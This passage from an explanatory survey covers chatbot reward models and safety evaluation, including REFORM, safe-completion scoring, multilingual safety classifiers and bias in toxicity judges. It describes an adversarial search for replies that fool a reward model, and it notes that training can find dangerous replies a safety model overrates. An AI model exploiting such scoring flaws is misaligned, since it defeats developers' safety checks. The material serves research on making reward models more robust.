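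The improvements in later detoxification concern text generators. The results on identifying toxicity are closer to an evaluator's task, but neither study trained a reward model and checked whether it favoured insults. A reward model could probably learn to penalize abuse more easily if its starting model already recognized it, but it would still need preference labels that gave abuse a low score. A developer who plans no further safety training would have good reason to filter, because the model starts out more toxic without filtering.

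### Searching for replies that a reward model misjudges

The most useful correctly labelled offensive examples for an evaluator are those it currently gets wrong. Crowdworkers supplied such examples for Meta's classifiers. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) instead used the reward model to help find them, with a method called REFORM.

They started with a reward model trained in the usual way on preference pairs, and with two chatbots. One had learned to write the kind of reply that raters preferred. The other had learned from the same data with the labels reversed, so it tended to write the kind that raters rejected. REFORM then works as follows:

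1. It selects the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that these influence the reward model most.
2. For each prompt, the reversed chatbot writes a new bad reply one token at a time. At each step it proposes its five most probable tokens, and the reward model scores the reply so far with each of them added.
3. The search chooses the token with the highest value of R(x, reply so far + token) + α log π⁻(token), where π⁻ is the reversed chatbot's probability for the token and α sets how much fluency matters.
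4. The ordinary chatbot writes a new good reply, with the search now favouring tokens that lower the score.
5. REFORM keeps a new bad reply only if it outscores the original preferred reply, and a new good reply only if it scores below the original rejected reply.
6. It pairs each of these with the original reply that it should lose to or beat, adds the pairs to the training data, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

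In one example, the prompt asks how to steal someone's personal data. The original preferred reply scored 3.38 and the rejected one 2.84. REFORM found a misspelt reply, with harmful advice and garbled names of security software, that scored 6.03. Both original replies also give harmful advice, so training on the corrected pair makes the reward model prefer fluent harmful advice to misspelt harmful advice, without training it to favour refusals.

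The search for underrated good replies was more useful in this respect. For a prompt about attacking a bank's computers, both original replies again helped with the attack, and the lower-scoring one received 2.08. REFORM produced a clumsy refusal with erratic capital letters, which scored −1.21. The new pair ranks the refusal above the harmful advice, a comparison missing from the original pair.

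Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two public preference datasets about safety, with reward models based on the language model Mistral 7B.

| | Anthropic HH | PKU BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original training pairs | 42,537 | 73,907 |
| Pairs with REFORM | 46,790 | 81,297 |
| Pairs with RRM, a competing method | 340,296 | 591,256 |
| Accuracy of original reward model | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| Accuracy with REFORM | 62.69% | 67.01% |

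REFORM added 10% to each dataset. Two new replies for each of the selected 5% would add that much only if every reply passed the check in step 5. But the search did not always find a misjudged bad reply, so it is unclear how strictly the researchers applied the check. Accuracy fell slightly, by at most nine of the 512 test pairs.

Mixing the new pairs with the old ones was essential. Further training the original BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone reduced its accuracy to 51.5%, about the same as guessing. Adding a term to keep the model's internal state close to the original raised accuracy only to 52.3%.

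REFORM's robustness test altered replies by padding them, capitalizing or repeating harmful words, or introducing misspellings. On average, REFORM's reward models lost less accuracy than ordinary ones or those trained with RRM, though they did slightly worse with capital letters. The test's formula alters only the preferred reply, so it measures whether a good reply still ranks higher when it is badly written. It doesn't measure whether the same changes can earn a harmful reply a high score.

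Chatbots trained on REFORM's scores, or using them to choose the best of 16 replies, were as readable as before and slightly less harmful according to Google's Gemini. This is encouraging, but Gemini is itself an LLM judge. Pathmanathan and Huang also didn't have people check the new labels. They relied on each chatbot to write the right kind of reply, and suggest that developers could have people review the results.

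The search also depends on what the chatbots are likely to write. Letting them propose ten or more tokens at each step uncovered more misjudged bad replies but made the replies less readable, so the researchers kept the limit at five. They do not claim the result holds for every rewording. A reward model could still overrate a kind of insult that neither chatbot would produce.

### The costs of reviewing offensive text

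With REFORM, people don't have to write abuse, and they only have to read it if they check the labels. Collecting attacks requires people to do both. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue contains 30,932 offensive messages, each labelled by at least three workers, so offensive text was read more than 90,000 times. The workers who were most successful at provoking the chatbots also tended to accept more tasks, so the exposure was probably concentrated among them. Xu and colleagues do not report how the work affected the workers.

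Automatic filtering reduces this exposure but also discards harmless text. Suppose a filter catches 80% of toxic pages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. In a collection of 8 million pages, of which 2.1% are toxic, it would remove about 134,000 toxic pages and 392,000 harmless ones. About three-quarters of the deleted pages would be harmless, because harmless pages far outnumber toxic ones in the collection.

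Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that mention a minority identity, such as a man saying that he is gay. They warn that filtering with Perspective API could remove text by African American authors and make language models worse at handling text by people who are not white. Meta's rule could make this worse, because it would delete everything a person had written if a classifier mistook their dialect for abuse in more than 12% of their posts.

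An evaluator trained on the remaining text would have few examples of good replies in that dialect, so its scores for such replies would be little better than guesses. If the dialect remained mainly in rejected replies, the evaluator could learn to penalize it. The reward models that Christian and colleagues tested similarly gave very low scores to the names of some groups.

Human review may not correct the bias. Xu and colleagues used only English-speaking annotators in the United States and decided most labels by consensus, which they acknowledge may miss what offends underrepresented groups. The same dataset could therefore lose harmless text by members of a minority and keep text that insults them.

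## Giving safety its own score

An evaluator trained on more labelled insults still gives each reply a single score. A developer can't tell from a middling score whether the reply is safe but dull or useful but dangerous. Many developers therefore use one model to score quality and another to score safety. They can then reject an unsafe reply however well written it is. If they change their rules on a topic such as medical advice, they have to relabel only the safety data.

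This arrangement relies heavily on the safety model, since the quality model may score dangerous instructions highly.

### From separate competitions to separate reward models

Researchers who built trained metrics mostly left safety to others. In 2021, the tenth Dialogue System Technology Challenge (DSTC10), a competition in which research teams work on the same problems with the same data, included one task on metrics and another on safety. Zhang, Sedoc and colleagues (2021) describe the results in *Automatic Evaluation and Moderation of Open-domain Dialogue Systems*. Nine teams entered the first task and built metrics, whose scores the organizers compared with human ratings of qualities such as naturalness and relevance. No team entered the second task, which was to build a chatbot that answers abuse politely.

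The organizers went ahead with the safety task themselves. They asked seven annotators from the United States, Europe and Asia whether 1,290 replies to toxic messages would suit a company's chatbot. Agreement was only 0.1 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low agreement to cultural differences.

The annotators also compared three chatbots' replies to 160 toxic messages, and flagged replies that were toxic or encouraged the user's behaviour. They flagged 14.9% of GPT-3's replies and 9.9% of BlenderBot 2.0's. The two chatbots had nearly the same BERTScore (0.831 and 0.836), which compares a reply's meaning with that of a human reply, so a developer who relied on it would have missed this difference.

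Developers of large chatbots later used both kinds of score in one system. Google's LaMDA had separate scorers for safety and quality, and in 2023 Meta trained Llama 2 with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. But reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so a developer with two scores has to combine them.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 using a new way of combining safety and helpfulness scores. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that the company had previously taught its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, and then either answer fully or refuse. This made the models sensitive to wording. For example, o3 gave detailed specifications when a user asked, in the style of an engineering exercise, how to ignite a firework material from a distance, but refused to give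 the same information when the request was worded more suspiciously.

The new method, called safe-completion, judges the reply instead of the user's apparent intent. One reward model gives the reply a safety score, s, from 0 for a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy to 1 for full compliance. Borderline or minor violations fall in between. Another gives it a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. A reply can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining a refusal and suggesting safe alternatives. The reward is

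r = h × s

Invented scores for four replies to a dangerous request show how this differs from taking an average.

| Reply | Helpfulness (h) | Safety (s) | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details removed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

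Averaging the helpfulness and safety scores gives the full instructions almost as much reward as the plain refusal, and weighting helpfulness slightly more would put the instructions ahead. The chatbot could also raise its reward by making the dangerous instructions clearer. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because a reply with a safety score of 0 earns a reward of 0 however helpful it is.

However, multiplication also gives the unexplained refusal a reward of 0, the same as the full instructions. If the helpfulness model scored every refusal 0, the chatbot would have no incentive to refuse, so the method depends on giving credit for explanations and alternatives.

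Before training the chatbot with this reward, OpenAI trained it on examples of direct answers, general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, and refusals that offer alternatives. It also rewrote its policy on crime, which had been to refuse anything that looked like a request for instructions. The new policy bars replies that would make the crime materially easier, so the chatbot may give a broad overview of how car thieves work. It should still refuse if the user states an intention to harm someone.

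### What safe-completion training achieved

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one trained to refuse and the other trained with safe-completion, with everything else the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides this training. A reasoning model graded four replies from each model to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

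In the controlled comparison, safe-completion made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear, and had little effect on safety when the request was plainly harmless or malicious. However, the model became slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 points on malicious ones.

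The failures also became less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

OpenAI also had people compare replies to 2,000 prompts about crime. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without seeing the company's policy.

| | Refusal training | Safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
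| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons won on helpfulness | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The gain in helpfulness is much larger than the gain in safety, but some of it follows from how OpenAI defined helpfulness. The reasoning model used a scale on which a plain refusal scores 1 out of 4 and a reply with suitable alternatives scores 3, so a model trained to offer alternatives will almost automatically score higher on malicious prompts. The human reviewers had no such scale, so their preference is better evidence.

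Neither comparison isolates the effect of multiplying the scores. The safe-completion model also learned from different example replies, and Yuan and colleagues did not train a version that averaged helpfulness and safety. Their results support the method as a whole, but a developer who copied only the formula might not get the same benefit.

The formula also works only if the safety score is accurate. In the table of invented scores, the full instructions (h = 0.9) would outscore the refusal with alternatives if the safety model mistakenly rated them above 0.67, since 0.9 × 0.67 is about 0.6. Reinforcement learning would tend to find any dangerous replies that the safety model overrated this badly.

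### Ten measures of quality, none of safety

After DSTC10, Zhang and colleagues planned to add toxicity and bias to the qualities that future metrics would measure. The evaluation track of the twelfth challenge, DSTC12, still kept quality and safety apart. In *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track*, Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues (2025) list ten qualities for the metrics to score, none of which concerns harm: empathy, trust, skill, talent, capability, relevance, non-repetition, proactivity, curiosity and overall quality.

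The metrics did not do well even on quality. The test set contained 120 conversations between students and six chatbots, on subjects such as finding an apartment. To encourage efficient methods, the organizers allowed only open models with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The best result came from the organizers' baseline, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that they prompted to score each quality from 1 to 5. Its average Spearman correlation with the students' ratings was 0.168.

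That average ignores minus signs. The baseline's correlations for trust, skill and proactivity were negative, so on those qualities it tended to give higher scores where people gave lower ones. With the signs kept, the average falls to 0.12. The organizers suggest that some entrants may have reversed the scale for some qualities, but that does not explain the negative results from the organizers' own baseline. All the metrics also favoured the chatbot from Mistral, which the students ranked much lower.

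Larger collections of quality labels can also lack examples of harm. For *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had GPT-4 identify faults in 122,648 replies from conversations written by GPT-3.5. Their original list of faults did not include offensive behaviour, because a safety filter had already screened the conversations. GPT-4 reported some anyway under "other", so they added an "antisocial" category, which made up less than 0.5% of the annotations.

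If that percentage refers to replies, at most about 600 of them were antisocial, too few to affect an evaluator's average accuracy much. The researchers acknowledge that they did not assess safety detection comprehensively, and they recommend using a dedicated safety evaluator alongside theirs.

### Safety classifiers in eight languages

The other task in DSTC12's evaluation track was to build such an evaluator. Given a conversation and a reply, a classifier had to estimate how likely the reply was to be unsafe. The organizers measured performance with ROC-AUC, which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher danger score to a randomly chosen unsafe reply than to a randomly chosen safe one:

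ROC-AUC = P( score of unsafe reply > score of safe reply )

Ties count as half. A perfect classifier scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| System | Multilingual test set | Cultural test set |
|---|---|---|
| Team 3 | 0.965 | 0.483 |
| Team 2 | 0.852 | 0.483 |
| Baseline: Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta | 0.810 | 0.513 |

The multilingual set came from two English sources, which the organizers translated into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish. Soda-Eval supplied 325 examples, half of them unsafe. CoSafe, a collection of conversations in which the dangerous request refers back to an earlier message, supplied 227. For instance, a user might mention a weapon and later ask only how to make "it".

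The cultural set contained 437 examples from SafeWorld, which covers customs and laws in 50 countries. None of the systems detected unsafe replies in it better than chance. If half the examples were unsafe, the standard error of a guessing classifier's score would be

√( (n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12 n₁n₀) ) ≈ 0.028

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of unsafe and safe replies. About 95% of guessing classifiers would therefore score between 0.45 and 0.55, as all three systems did. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that the teams' further training may have made their models forget something that the baseline knew about cultural differences. But a gap of 0.03 between the baseline and the teams is too small to show that.

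The organizers ranked the systems by an average that gave the cultural set the same weight as one language. Team 3 therefore finished first with 0.905, which would look excellent to a developer who saw no other figure.

Even a ROC-AUC of 0.965 is limited evidence that a classifier would work well as a reward. ROC-AUC compares replies from different conversations, so a classifier can score well partly by recognizing dangerous conversations. But during training, the safety model has to compare several replies to the same message.

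### How GPT-4o and one person labelled the test sets

The labels for these tests relied heavily on language models. For CoSafe, several chatbots answered the dangerous requests, GPT-4o labelled each answer safe or unsafe, and a human annotator checked the answers labelled unsafe. Mendonça and colleagues describe no such check of the answers labelled safe. If GPT-4o labelled a harmful answer safe, a classifier that correctly flagged it could be marked wrong.

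For the cultural set, GPT-4o labeled each custom or law by whether breaking it would be a safety problem. Chatbots then answered questions about the situations, and GPT-4o labeled each answer by whether it involved the violation. One graduate student in computational linguistics validated the test labels. One person probably could not judge safety by the customs of 50 countries, so errors in the labels may account for some of the poor results.

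The definition of safety may account for more. The organizers called a reply unsafe if it involved one of seven hazards, including violent crime, weapons capable of mass casualties, suicide and hate. A reply can break a local custom without involving any of them, so a classifier trained on these hazards might label replies correctly under this definition and still fail the cultural test.

Translation was another source of error. The organizers chose GPT-4o-mini over GPT-4o because it was cheaper and scored about the same on an automatic measure of translation quality (0.715 versus 0.712). When people checked the translated test sets, they found errors that changed whether a reply was safe. For example, dropping the word "not" could turn a warning into advice that still carries the original "safe" label.

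The organizers had GPT-4o translate the test sets again, and human checks confirmed that it corrected the examples GPT-4o-mini had gotten wrong. They did not report retranslating the development data, which contained over 200,000 training examples from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and two other collections. Classifiers trained on those translations may therefore have learned from some wrong labels. A developer who translates a safety dataset should have speakers of each language check the labels as well as the wording.

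Only three of the eleven teams that registered for the evaluation track took part, with two in each task, so it is hard to know how much better a larger field would have done. It is also hard to know why Team 3 did so well on the multilingual set, because it did not describe its system. The names of its submissions suggest that it trained Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama on the development data.

### When the toxicity detector changes

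Developers often measure offensive language with Perspective API, the commercial detector that Gehman and colleagues used to find toxic web pages. Its scores for the same text have changed considerably over time. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored the prompts that Gehman and colleagues had published in 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

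Scores changed most for the most toxic text. Gehman and colleagues had chosen 25,000 sentences with scores of at least 0.75, but in 2023 only 5,228 sentences in the whole collection scored that high. The sentences were the same, so a developer who filtered them with the same cut-off in both years would have got different training data.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored replies from HELM, a public benchmark that compares language models. HELM's ranking mixed results from different versions of Perspective, because each model's replies were scored when the model was added. On the benchmark's main measure of toxicity, rescoring changed the results of 13 of the 37 models and the positions of 24. With the same replies, OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first is the least toxic.

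One method for reducing toxicity seemed to improve by almost 10 points within months of its publication, also because Perspective had changed. The researchers found no announcement explaining such a large shift. They advise developers to save their chatbots' replies, record the date of each score, and rescore everything before comparing systems. Benchmark maintainers can also rescore a fixed set of texts whenever they add a model, to check whether the detector has changed.

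This advice will soon be impossible to follow with Perspective. The service stopped accepting new users in February 2026 and will close at the end of the year, according to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026). Yue and Vance expect researchers to replace it with language models, which may make different mistakes.

### Language models that read "you" as toxic

Yue and Vance tested seven language models on comments from news sites. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and the open model Qwen labelled 1.25 million comments, and the other five labelled a sample of about 61,000. Crowdworkers had already rated the comments, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic. The table shows how often two of Anthropic's models and a single crowdworker called a comment toxic when fewer than half its raters did. "You" here includes related words such as "your".

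| Non-toxic comments | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | One crowdworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without "you" | 12.1% | 16.5% | 5.9% |
| With four or more uses of "you" | 50.9% | 51.5% | 10.0% |

Comments that address someone are sometimes ruder, and the crowdworkers might have missed a subtle insult. To test whether the word "you" itself mattered, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" in replies that almost all raters considered harmless. The share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in other harmless replies raised the share flagged from 9.8% to 14.6%. Haiku judged one friendly reply recommending an article to be toxic when it used "you" and harmless when it used "they".

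This would distort a filter for training data. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that started a thread contained "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. A developer who used Haiku to clean forum data would therefore lose many harmless exchanges between people, the examples a dialogue evaluator most needs.

Yue and Vance told Haiku that addressing someone is not toxic in itself, but this strengthened the false impression that toxicity rises further down a thread. Letting the model reason at length before answering also strengthened it. Showing the model the comment that each reply answered did not help either.

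The definition in the prompt also has a large effect on how much text is flagged. In a set of Reddit conversations that researchers collected by searching for hateful words, Haiku flagged 47.6% of comments when asked about toxicity and 14.8% when asked about hate speech. Human raters labelled 23.6% as hate speech. Some of the difference between Haiku's two figures is legitimate, because an insult can be toxic without being hateful. But a developer who asked about toxicity would remove about three times as many comments as one who asked about hate speech.

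The bias may matter less for scoring chatbots' replies. In conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, where most safe messages address the other speaker, Haiku was no more likely to flag a safe message if it contained "you". It still flagged messages with three or more such words more often than those with none. A developer can easily check a safety judge for this bias by changing the pronouns in a few hundred harmless replies and scoring them again.

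General agreement with human labels may not reveal a specific weakness in an evaluator. When Haiku rated comments from 0 to 100, it agreed with the crowdworkers better than Google's Gemma did, but it tracked changes in toxicity within a thread less accurately.

### Experts and crowdworkers

Every test of a safety score also depends on whose judgement counts as correct. In *DICES Dataset*, 104 people rated each of 350 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. A trust and safety expert labelled the same conversations, and five others verified each label. The experts and the majority of the crowd disagreed on 34% of the conversations. The experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe" in 30%, and the opposite happened in 4%.

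The experts who labelled the conversations also write safety guidelines, so they may have recognized violations that the crowd did not know about. They may also have applied the rules more strictly than most users would want. The reviewers in OpenAI's human evaluation did not see the company's policy. If they resembled the DICES crowd, they may have rated some replies safe that a specialist would reject, whichever explanation is right.

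Most safety datasets have only three to five raters per conversation, which makes the majority label partly a matter of chance. Suppose that 40% of people would call a reply unsafe. With a hundred raters, the majority would almost certainly say "safe". With five, the chance of a majority saying "unsafe" is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

so about a third of such replies would get the label that most people disagree with.

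How a developer turns ratings into a safety score can also change which reply the chatbot learns to give. Suppose the 40% reply has a helpfulness score of 0.9, and a more cautious reply has a helpfulness score of 0.6 and a safety score of 1.

| How the developer sets the risky reply's safety score | Safety | Reward for risky reply | Reward for cautious reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of a large crowd says "safe" | 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
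| Share of the crowd that says "safe" | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Expert says "unsafe" | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

With the majority label, training would favour the risky reply. With the crowd's average or the expert's label, it would favour the cautious one.
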